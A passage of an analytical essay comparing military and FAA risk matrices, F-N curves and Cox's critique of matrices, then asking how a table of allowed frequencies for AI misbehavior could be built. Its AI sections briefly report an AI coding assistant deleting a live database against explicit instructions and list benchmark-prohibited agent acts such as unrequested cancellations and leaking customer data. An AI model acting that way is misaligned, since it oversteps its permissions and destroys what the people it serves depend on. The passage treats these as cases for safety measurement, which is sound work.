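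The numbers come from an appendix that is guidance only, and each program must document the definitions it uses. The program must also choose an exposure unit, the quantity over which it measures probability. The Department of Defense suggests units such as flight hours, missile firings, miles driven or the life of one item. The choice of unit can change the risk rating. Suppose a fatal mishap has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Measured per hour, the probability is rated remote and the risk serious. Over an aircraft's life of 10,000 flight hours, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻², which is rated probable, and the risk is high.

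No rating in this matrix prohibits a system outright. An official with the appropriate authority must accept every known risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the system's users must formally agree first. Programs can use a modified matrix if they get formal approval.

For software, the department uses a second grid that replaces likelihood with how much autonomy and control the software has. This factor and the severity of a possible mishap determine how thoroughly engineers must analyze and test the software. As with development assurance levels in aviation, high severity combined with high autonomy and control requires more work but does not make the design unacceptable.

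### The FAA's matrix for managing safety

The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) contains another matrix, for problems and planned changes that affect more than one part of the agency. This matrix has five severity categories and seven likelihood categories, which range from "frequent" (at least 10⁻⁵ per flight hour) to "extremely improbable" (below 10⁻¹⁰). Some of its terms are also used in aircraft certification, but with different meanings.

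| Term | In aircraft certification | In the safety management matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Extremely remote | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | Three or more deaths, or at least one death and the loss of a crewed aircraft |

If a failure kills two people and the airplane still lands safely, the failure is therefore catastrophic in certification but only hazardous in this matrix. In the military standard, a single death makes a failure catastrophic.

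A hazard can have several effects. A team estimates the severity and likelihood of each, plots them on the grid, and gives the hazard the rating of its highest-risk effect. The FAA derived the boundaries between high, medium and low risk from accident data, and it has separate grids for commercial and general aviation. It prefers calculated or measured probabilities to expert opinion. If an analysis relies largely on judgment, the team may not use the lowest likelihood category, but experts can still claim that something happens less than once in a billion flight hours.

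Both FAA grids sort hazards by severity and likelihood, but the agency uses them for different decisions. In certification, the boundary is a pass-or-fail limit, so a manufacturer whose design has a hazardous condition at 10⁻⁵ per hour must normally change something before the airplane can be certified. In safety management, the ratings help officials decide which hazards to address first and who may accept the risk. A high risk requires mitigation, and only the most senior managers can accept it. A medium risk is acceptable without further mitigation but must be tracked, while a low risk only has to be documented and reported.

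Safety managers need this flexibility partly because they often find hazards in aircraft that are already flying. Under FAA policy, if an operation continues after someone identifies a hazard, officials have accepted the risk, even if no one signed for it. By that reasoning, officials accepted the 737 MAX's estimated risk when they let it keep flying after the Lion Air crash.

A pass-or-fail limit also needs more accurate frequency estimates than a ranking does. If every estimate is ten times too low, the hazards stay in the same order, but some that should fail will pass. Separately, the matrix itself can introduce ranking errors.

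### Lines of equal risk

One common measure of risk is expected harm:

expected harm per hour = frequency per hour × harm per event

If we hold expected harm constant at R and write f for the frequency and C for the harm, then f = R ÷ C. Taking logarithms gives

log f = log R − log C

On a chart of frequency against harm with logarithmic axes, a limit that keeps expected harm constant is a straight line with a slope of −1. An event that does ten times as much harm must be ten times rarer. If a matrix's boundary is steeper than this, the allowed frequency falls faster than the harm grows, so large accidents face a stricter standard than their expected harm alone would justify.

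We can't calculate how quickly aviation's failure limits tighten across all its severity classes, because the classes have no common unit of harm. The less severe classes depend on crew workload, safety margins and discomfort, and nobody has said how to weigh these against deaths. We can make the comparison for failures that kill people.

| Deaths | Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Expected deaths per flight hour at the limit |
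|---|---|---|---|
| 1 passenger | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 400 | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

One death at 10⁻⁷ and a hundred deaths at 10⁻⁹ are on the same line of equal risk, since both give 10⁻⁷ expected deaths. A failure that kills two people is also catastrophic, so it has the same 10⁻⁹ limit, which allows fifty times fewer expected deaths. The limit stays at 10⁻⁹ above two deaths, so the expected number of deaths it allows grows with the number killed. To keep expected deaths at 10⁻⁷, the limit for a failure that kills 400 people would have to be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

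The scheme therefore sets a much stricter limit on failures that would kill two people than on those that would kill one, but the limit gets no stricter as the number of deaths rises further. This makes some sense because the FAA normally classes any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, and such a failure endangers everyone on board, however many people that is.

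The military matrix is easier to check because its severity categories have dollar values. If we take its example probabilities and the smallest loss in each category, a $1 million loss becomes a high risk at a probability of 10⁻², and a $10 million loss at 10⁻³. The expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, so this part of the boundary follows a line of equal risk.

The boundary for serious risk keeps the expected loss constant for only part of its length. A $100,000 loss becomes serious at a probability of 10⁻² and a $1 million loss at 10⁻³, for an expected loss of $1,000 each. A $10 million loss becomes serious at 10⁻⁶, where the expected loss is only $10. The expected loss drops because the remote category spans three powers of ten, while the two categories above it span one each. The standard does not explain the extra width, so the drop may not be a deliberate choice to be a hundred times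 stricter about the largest losses.

### Should large accidents face a stricter limit?

A limit on likelihood and severity is called a risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that it can be a single value, such as an expected harm, or several pairs of likelihood and severity. An F-N curve has a pair for every number of deaths N, where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Its advantage over a matrix is that it has no severity classes, so the limit need not jump between one death and two.

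To draw the curve, an analyst calculates F(N), the total frequency of all accidents that kill at least N people, for each N. Suppose a chemical plant could have one kind of accident that kills 10 people, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and another that kills 100, at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Then F(10) is 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, because both accidents kill at least 10 people, and F(100) is 2 × 10⁻⁷. Adding F(N) for every N from 1 up gives the expected number of deaths per year, which is 7 × 10⁻⁵ for this plant.

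The FAA has a simpler version of this calculation. When a hazard is close to a boundary on the FAA's safety management matrix, the agency tells teams to consider adding the probability of each effect to the probabilities of all the more severe ones. The sum is the probability of an effect at least that severe.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart as the curve. In the Netherlands, authorities planning land use around hazardous sites have used this line for accidents that kill ten people or more:

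F(N) = 10⁻³ ÷ N² per year

The line allows accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, and accidents with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years (10⁻⁷ per year). Its slope is −2, so accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The example plant is under the line at 10 deaths but over it at 100.

People who favor a steep line argue that the number of deaths understates the harm of a large accident. A disaster that kills a thousand people can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and make the public lose trust in an industry, while a thousand accidents with one death each, spread over many years, would have few of these effects.

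The main objection is that a steep line can favor the option that kills more people on average. Suppose one plant's only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year, while another's kills 10 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year. The first plant breaks the Dutch limit and the second just meets it, so a regulator who enforced the line strictly would reject the first and approve the second. But the first plant has an expected 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per year and the second has 10⁻⁴, five times as many.

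I'd rather regulators counted the additional harms directly, as part of an accident's severity, and then applied a line of equal risk. If a disaster would also close the region's only hospital, analysts can estimate the harm from the closure. An exponent of two instead treats total harm as growing with the square of the number of deaths, so each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts ten times as much as each death in one that kills 10, an assumption that is hard to see from the slope of the line. A steeper line makes more sense when nobody can estimate the wider damage but there is good reason to think it would be large.

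### Why limits on each hazard do not cap the total

An F-N curve includes every accident that a site could have, but the aviation limits apply to each failure condition separately, so they don't cap the total rate, which grows with the number of conditions. Suppose an airplane has 200 major failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Together they occur at 2 × 10⁻³ per hour, or once every 500 hours. Every condition passes, although a single major condition at that rate would exceed its limit by a factor of 200. The catastrophic limit was meant to control the total, but that works only if an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, as was assumed when the limit was set.

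Risk matrices have the same weakness, and an analyst can make it worse by dividing hazards too finely. The FAA policy assumes about 10 million flight hours a year to convert probabilities into dates. At that level of traffic, a hazard that causes fatal accidents at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would cause three a year. If a team divides it into ten narrower hazards of 3 × 10⁻⁸ each, each falls into a lower likelihood category, but together they still cause three fatal accidents a year.

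The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024) warns teams not to divide hazards unnecessarily, particularly those with similar causes, controls and effects, because they could end up with several low risks in place of a few higher ones. It also asks them to consider whether minor failures could combine into something more severe or more likely than any one of them alone. Neither instruction sets a maximum for total risk, so teams have to use their judgment.

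Regulators can set limits on the total instead. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. These limits apply to the danger to a person, so dividing a plant's faults into smaller ones does not make the limits easier to meet. But someone has to estimate and add up all the important contributions to that danger, which British aviation officials wanted to avoid when they gave each condition an equal share.

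A rule can also include both kinds of limit. For high-risk AI systems, the European Union's AI Act requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. It does not give a number for either.

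## What is wrong with risk matrices, and does it affect the aviation limits?

A risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order even when every estimate behind it is correct. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) defined a hazard's risk as its likelihood multiplied by its severity and checked how well matrix ratings agree with it. He concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent, and can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Most of his objections concern matrices that people use to set priorities, but several also apply to limits that a design must meet, as in aircraft certification.

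### How correct estimates produce a wrong ranking

Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix divides each scale at 0.5. The matrix rates a hazard high if it is above 0.5 on both scales, low if it is below 0.5 on both, and medium otherwise.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
| B | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.49 | Medium |

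Hazard B has almost twice the risk of hazard A but a lower rating, so an organization that worked down from the top of its list would deal with A first.

Errors like this are fairly uncommon if hazards are spread evenly across both scales and likelihood is unrelated to severity, so the matrix's ratings are crude but still informative. Under those conditions, a hazard rated high has less risk than one rated medium in about 2 percent of high-medium pairs, and a hazard rated medium has less risk than one rated low in about 17 percent of medium-low pairs.

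### What a consistent matrix has to look like

Cox proposed three conditions that a risk matrix should meet. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains them and their consequences.

- **Weak consistency:** every hazard with the top rating has a greater risk than every hazard with the bottom rating.
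- **Betweenness:** if likelihood and severity rise together, a hazard cannot go from the bottom rating to the top without passing through a rating in between.
- **Consistent coloring:** hazards with equal risk get the same rating. No grid can achieve this everywhere, because lines of equal risk slope across the cells, so Cox requires it only for the top and bottom ratings.

Weak consistency means that a high cell can never share an edge with a low one. For example, a matrix might rate every hazard with a severity above 0.5 as high and all others as low. A hazard with a severity of 0.51 and a likelihood of 0.1 would then be rated high with a risk of about 0.05, while one with a severity of 0.49 and a likelihood of 0.9 would be rated low with a risk of about 0.44. This happens at any shared edge because the line of equal risk through the edge's midpoint crosses both cells, so some hazards in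 the low cell are riskier than some in the high cell. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three ratings.

High cells also cannot be in the bottom row or the leftmost column, because likelihood can be almost zero in that row and severity can be almost zero in that column, so the risk can be almost zero. Betweenness rules out every two-by-two matrix, since a hazard that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 on both scales goes straight from low to high.

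The three conditions together leave only one way to assign three ratings in a three-by-three matrix and one way in a four-by-four matrix. In the smaller matrix, only the top right cell is high. The larger one looks like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 0.5–0.75 | Low | Medium | High | High |
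| 0.25–0.5 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 0–0.25 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Even this matrix ranks some hazards in the wrong order. A hazard that is certain to occur and has a severity of 0.24 is rated low, though its risk is 0.24, while a hazard with a probability and severity of 0.26 each is rated medium, though its risk is 0.07. The conditions guarantee the right order only between hazards rated high and hazards rated low. If hazards are spread evenly across the grid, only 22 percent of pairs consist of one high and one low hazard, compared with 12 percent in the three-by-three matrix.

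Cox's conditions also assume that expected harm is the right measure of risk. A regulator that wants to be stricter about disasters than their expected harm would justify has no reason to accept all of the conditions. For example, the conditions imply a low rating for everything in the rarest category, however severe. The US military's matrix rates a catastrophe as a medium risk even in its rarest category, which seems reasonable because its catastrophic category has no upper limit on deaths or losses.

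### When the most severe hazards are also the rarest

The matrix does much worse when likelihood falls as severity rises. In Cox's example, the two are linked by a formula:

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

With the two-by-two matrix, hazards on this line get the following ratings.

| Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.07 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
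| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |

A hazard on the line gets a low rating only if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. Every hazard in that range has a risk above 0.125, while every hazard with a medium rating has a risk below 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of hazards with different ratings in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless".

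In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, situations where people use matrices. They reason that risk management has already made the most severe hazards rarer.

Aviation's limits are designed to make hazards rarer the more severe they are, so the hazards that remain after certification should tend to follow this pattern. If a safety manager later ranks them with a risk matrix, the ratings will probably be less informative than they would have been before the limits were applied.

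The evidence that this reverses rankings in practice is weak. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order. The Epstein-Barr virus, which it rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the infections it rated low had risks from 0.003 to 3. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four imaginary hazards from a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these had medium ratings but less risk than an infection with a low rating.

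The thousandfold range within the low rating is better evidence of a problem, which Cox calls range compression. But the calculated risks depend partly on judgment. The researchers gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, a much milder infection, a severity of 10. Because TT virus was far more common among donors, its calculated risk was thirty times that of HIV. Other severity values could reverse that order, so the ranking they treated as correct when checking the matrix is not objective.

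### Do logarithmic scales solve the problem?

Vatanpour and colleagues report that Levine proposed logarithmic scales in 2012 to remedy range compression. On a logarithmic scale, each category is a fixed multiple of the one below it.

Suppose every category of likelihood and severity spans a factor of ten. The risks within any one cell then span a factor of a hundred. The cell one category higher in severity and one lower in likelihood has the same range of risks, so all the cells on that diagonal can share a rating. On the next diagonal up, both ends of the range are ten times higher. The ratings therefore always put hazards two diagonals apart in the right order. They put hazards one diagonal apart in the wrong order in only about one in 24 pairs, if the hazards lie evenly within their cells on a logarithmic scale.

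Hazards that become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in severity would lie along the same diagonal, so the matrix would rate them the same, though it would not rank them in the wrong order. Vatanpour and colleagues quote Levine as concluding that matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated.

The benefit also depends on categories of even width. Because the US military's "remote" category is so wide, its matrix rates a $10 million loss with a probability of two in a million as serious, although the expected loss is $20. The matrix rates a $900,000 loss with a probability of nine in a thousand as medium, although the expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from an earlier edition of the military standard in which the larger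 of two fuel leaks gets the lower rating.

### Errors in published matrices

Practitioners have complained that Cox's examples are unrealistic. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends risk matrices, lists Cox's objections among their limitations. In a reply to the critics, Talbot argues that hardly anyone uses two-by-two matrices and that the critics chose poorly designed examples.

Matrices from the oil and gas industry suggest that poor design is common. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers used them, and Thomas's master's thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), reviewed 30 of these papers along with several risk management standards. According to a summary in JPT, the society's magazine, most of the papers assigned colors inconsistently. Some red cells, which mark unacceptable risks, had less risk than some yellow cells,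 which mark risks to monitor. The summary also says that no scientific method exists for choosing category ranges, so many practitioners use the ranges in their company's documents.

A small change in the boundary between two ranges can reorder the hazards. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold made this point in a talk and that none of the standards bodies he cited had addressed it. He also said that all the papers his team analyzed distorted the scale of at least one axis. The magazine gives the number of papers as about 1,300, which is hard to reconcile with the thesis's 30, so the finding may cover far fewer papers than the magazine reports.

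These reviews show that organizations publish inconsistent matrices, but not that the matrices led to worse decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

### How people misread scores and words

Many matrices number their categories from 1 to 5. These numbers are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the categories but not the distance between them. Primatech, a process safety company, observes that practitioners tend to treat the levels as evenly spaced even when each is many times greater than the last.

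Multiplying such numbers can reverse a ranking. Suppose that each level is five times greater than the one below.

| Hazard | Likelihood level | Severity level | Product of the levels | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 625 × 1 = 625 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 × 25 = 125 |

Hazard D gets the higher score but has only a fifth of hazard C's risk. Adding the levels would give the right order, 6 for C and 5 for D, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) goes further, and Vatanpour and colleagues describe it as a case against all the common methods of scoring risk by judgment.

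Verbal descriptions of probability cause similar problems because people interpret them differently. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which intelligence analysts took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20 percent to an 80 percent chance. Defining the terms may not be enough, since *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) reports that Budescu and colleagues found interpretations differed even when people had guidelines.

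Official definitions also differ. A team that assumed "remote" means the same thing in the FAA's safety management matrix and the military's example scale could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

#### Two experiments with the public

Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people understand risk matrices in two randomized online experiments. The participants matched the British population by age and sex, and the hazards were hypothetical floods. In the main test, people answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a flood's likelihood more.

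In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a paragraph of text or one of three matrices. The matrices had equal rectangular cells, square cells, or cells that grew larger toward the severe and likely end. People with the standard rectangular matrix got an average of 7.6 questions right, compared with 7.2 for those with the text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than text, and its average was still just 7.75. On simpler questions, such as how likely a particular flood was, people got nearly seven out of eight right with any of the matrices. They could find a hazard on the grid but struggled to say how much worse it was than another.

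The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the axes. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times greater than the last. People who saw the second set of labels averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for the others. Their advantage shrank somewhat but remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading those labels directly. Whether the explanation of the levels was on the axes or in a separate key made no overall difference.

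The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the same Cambridge team, reports that the score rose from 7 out of 18 with the usual matrix to 11 with the redesigned one. That is a large gain from an easy change, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

The participants were members of the public who saw only one or two hazards at a time, so the scores may not apply to safety engineers. But specialists also have trouble with logarithmic scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93 percent correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56 percent did so when both scales were logarithmic. Levine's remedy therefore makes the ratings more accurate but the grid harder to read, unless the labels show how quickly the levels grow.

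### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly value the discussion they produce. Talbot says matrices keep a workshop on track and draw decision-makers' attention to the highest priorities, and that the discussion can be more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning matrices. They think building one can prompt staff to consider what could go wrong and how well prepared they are, as long as the result informs the decision rather than determining it.

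The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives matrices a similarly modest role, as a coarse way to sort hazards. It warns that experts who know the matrix may bias their estimates, consciously or not. This is a real temptation, since Pickering's *Risk Matrices* lists justifying a proposal among the common uses of a matrix. A team could reduce the bias by recording its estimates of likelihood and severity before anyone looks up the rating.

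This defense is convincing for workshops, but it does not support using the ratings to allocate money. Suppose fixing one high-rated hazard costs $10 million and prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year. The same money could fix ten medium-rated hazards and prevent 0.005 expected deaths a year from each, or 0.05 in total. The matrix doesn't include cost, so fixing the highest-rated hazard first would prevent fewer deaths for the same money. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) makes the same objection, that the best use of resources depends on far more than likelihood and severity.

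Teams can also discuss risks without rating them. A guest article on aviation matrices published by Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, recommends that teams map out how accidents could happen and check that the most important safeguards are adequate and reliable, instead of debating whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4. This is closer to what engineers do when they build a fault tree.

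### Which objections also apply to pass-or-fail limits?

Certification doesn't need to put failure conditions in order, so several of the objections matter much less.

| Objection | Effect on a ranking | Effect on a pass-or-fail limit |
|---|---|---|
| Very different risks share a rating | Gives no guide to which should come first | Little, because each condition only has to pass |
| A smaller risk can get a higher rating | Puts hazards in the wrong order | Little, because a condition does not compete with others |
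| People treat scores as quantities | Can reverse the order | Little, because engineers calculate with failure rates |
| Class boundaries are abrupt | Small changes can reorder hazards | A borderline choice of class can change the limit a hundredfold |
| Severity is a matter of judgment | Teams produce different rankings | The wrong class leads to the wrong limit |
| Analysts can split a hazard | Each part ranks lower than the whole | Each part can pass when the whole would fail |
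| A single estimate hides uncertainty | The order looks firmer than it is | The true rate can be above the limit when the estimate is below it |

The FAA's certification grid has only two ratings, so it cannot satisfy Cox's conditions. Under the grid, a failure that would kill one passenger is unacceptable at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, while one that would kill 400 people is acceptable at 10⁻⁹, although the second has twice as many expected deaths. This would be a serious fault if the FAA used the grid to decide which failure to fix first. But an airplane must meet both limits to be certified, so the FAA does not need to compare the two failures.

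#### Abrupt boundaries and uncertain severity

An average probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour is a tenth of the limit if engineers class the failure condition as major, but ten times the limit if they class it as hazardous. The descriptions of these classes differ mainly in degree, such as whether the condition reduces safety margins "significantly" or "greatly". Changing the class changes the limit by a factor of 100, whereas the FAA's leeway is only two or three times the limit. Engineers also know the limits when they choose the class, which creates the kind of bias that the Ministry of Defence warns about.

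A limit drawn as a line on an F-N chart would avoid the jumps, but only for deaths or other harms measured in a common unit.

Cox argues that nobody can assign a severity category objectively when the consequences are uncertain, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. This can happen in certification too. Suppose a failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and ends in a crash one time in a hundred. One analyst might record a major condition at 10⁻⁶, which passes, and another might record a catastrophic condition at 10⁻⁸, which is ten times over the limit. The 737 MAX showed how much can depend on this choice. Requiring analysts to record both outcomes would catch the problem here, but only with a sound estimate of how often the failure ends in a crash.

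#### Splitting hazards

Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment techniques as acknowledging that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. If a hazard is split into several smaller risks, a matrix therefore cannot combine their ratings into one for the whole hazard.

Aviation's limits are less vulnerable to splitting than most risk matrices, because they apply to states of the aircraft. If ten faults can each disable the brakes, analysts add their rates in a fault tree, and the total has to meet the limit. This protection weakens if analysts divide the state itself, for example by treating brake failure on wet and dry runways as separate conditions.

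#### Uncertainty in the estimate

A risk matrix shows each hazard as a single point, no matter how uncertain its likelihood is. Primatech notes that high-severity, low-likelihood hazards, which matter most in its field, also have the most uncertain risks. The same is probably true of aviation's catastrophic failure conditions, whose rates engineers calculate because they cannot observe them.

Suppose a manufacturer's best estimate for a catastrophic condition is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, half the limit. The table shows the results if the true rate is equally likely to be above or below that estimate and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

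| The true rate is 95 percent likely to be within | Average of the possible rates, per flight hour | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 of the estimate | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11% |
| A factor of 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 28% |
| A factor of 30 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 34% |

The best estimate is comfortably below the limit, but if it is uncertain by a factor of 10, the average is right at the limit. If it is uncertain by a factor of 30, the average is more than twice the limit. The average exceeds the best estimate because the true rate can be much further above the estimate than below it. A rate ten times higher than the estimate is 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ above it, while a rate ten times lower is only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ below it.

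A cautious regulator would therefore demand a lower estimate when the data are poor. The FAA instead allows leeway when data are imprecise, but it compensates with requirements that do not depend on the estimate, above all the rule against catastrophic single failures. Without such requirements, a limit of one in a billion would be only as reliable as the calculation used to show compliance.

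## What would a table of allowed frequencies for AI misbehavior contain?

A table of allowed frequencies for AI misbehavior would need a list of misbehaviors, severity classes, an exposure unit, a tolerable total for each class, and a way to divide that total among the misbehaviors. Aviation has a method for each of these, but little of the content applies to AI. The parts also depend on one another. For example, nobody can say how many catastrophes are tolerable without first deciding what counts as one.

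### Listing the misbehaviors

Aircraft engineers derive their list of failure conditions from the airplane's functions, such as braking. The developer of a general-purpose AI system can't fully do this, because customers decide what to use the system for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what such a system can do depends on its context, prompts and connected tools. It also reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

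Researchers have published a growing number of taxonomies of AI harms, but these help only partly in building a frequency table. The table has to list behaviors that someone can count, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, whereas a taxonomy might list only the broader harm, "loss of privacy".

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a more systematic way to start. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. To apply it to AI, assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's features, including its capabilities, its specialized knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They look for hazards in each and trace how those hazards could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues expect any such search to miss some hazards, and they recommend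 leaving a buffer in the risk estimate for them.

The list is much easier to write for one narrow job. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists prohibited behavior for two sets of test tasks. In τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, an agent may not cancel a booking unless the customer asks, refund the wrong amount, open an account without checking the caller's identity, or reveal another customer's personal data. In GAIA, which consists of research questions, an agent may not invent facts or run harmful code.

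A named person's phone number can be the correct answer to a GAIA question, but giving one customer's number to another is a violation for an airline agent. Each entry in the list therefore has to describe the setting as well as the act. The FAA's definition of a failure condition similarly takes account of the phase of flight and the operating conditions.

### Choosing severity classes

Aviation's severity classes cover injuries, the condition of the airplane and the workload of the crew. AI misbehavior can also lose money, expose private information or corrupt records, so most of the class descriptions would need replacing. But the FAA also grades a failure partly by how well the airplane and crew could handle another problem afterward, and that idea applies well to AI. If an agent switches off a company's backups or activity logs, the same reasoning puts that act in a severe class, even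 if no one has been hurt yet.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level severity scale for ten kinds of AI harm, from deaths and financial losses to damage to privacy and democratic norms. Its "catastrophic" level starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas two deaths are enough in aviation. The scale suits comparisons of risks to whole societies, but a regulator who used it for single incidents would have to put a failure that killed a thousand people below the top level.

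#### Why the same act can belong in any class

Suppose an agent deletes a file without permission. If the file is a temporary copy, nobody is harmed. If it is the only copy of a dissertation, a student loses years of work, and if it is a hospital's record of drug allergies, a patient could die. Rabanser and colleagues mention in their instructions for grading errors that deleting a table from a test database may be harmless. The same command can also be run on a live database. In one of the incidents that motivated their work, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

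An aircraft manufacturer has less trouble with this because it knows where each part will go and what depends on it. An AI developer often doesn't know what permissions its customers will give an agent, or whether they keep backups.

There are at least three ways to assign a class. In the table's example, an agent deletes a company's customer database without permission, and staff restore it from a backup within an hour.

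| Basis for the class | Class in this case | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | The same as for every other unauthorized deletion | Analysts can count acts from logs | Temporary files and medical records share a class |
| The actual harm | Mild, because staff lost an hour | Needs no guesswork about what might have happened | Depends on luck, and some harm appears much later |
| The worst credible harm | Severe, because the backup could have failed | Treats a near miss as a warning | People disagree about what is credible |

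Actual harm is a poor basis for a safety limit. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results. But anyone who guessed a reference could get into an account the same way, and a table based on actual harm would not count the skipped check as a failure until someone did.

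Classifying misbehavior by its worst credible harm is closer to what aircraft engineers do, but "credible" needs a limit, because almost any act could contribute to a death if enough else went wrong. The FAA has engineers combine worsening circumstances only if they expect them to occur together, and it does not let them rely on the crew's response in place of proper design. For an AI agent, having a person approve each deletion could justify a milder class if there is evidence that reviewers notice bad requests. Boeing relied on untested assumptions about how pilots would respond, and this went badly wrong.

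It may work best to divide the job. The developer would measure how often the system performs each act, and the organization deploying it, which knows the permissions and backups, would decide how much harm the act could credibly do there. If a developer sells an agent for work on live databases, it should assume a live database when judging harm, just as a manufacturer assumes low visibility for an airplane built to land in it.

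### Choosing an exposure unit

Large airplanes have a natural exposure unit in the flight hour. AI systems have several candidates.

| Exposure unit | What it suits | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response | False or harmful answers | One job may take a single response or hundreds |
| Conversation | Chat assistants, and behavior that develops over many exchanges | Conversations vary greatly in length |
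| Agent task | Unwanted actions while doing a job | A developer can divide one job into many tasks |
| Agent hour | Agents that run for long periods | A faster model does more in an hour |
| Year of a model's deployment | Rare events that would affect a whole society | Takes no account of how heavily people use the model |

For a single system, it matters little whether the limit is set per task or per hour, as long as someone converts it correctly. If every task takes two hours, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per task is the same as 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The choice matters more when one limit applies to systems that work differently. Suppose a regulator has one-hour tasks in mind and considers 10⁻⁶ per task and 10⁻⁶ per agent hour to be the same limit. Two agents then apply for approval.

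| Agent | Length of a task | Misbehavior rate per task | Misbehavior rate per hour | Per-task limit | Per-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
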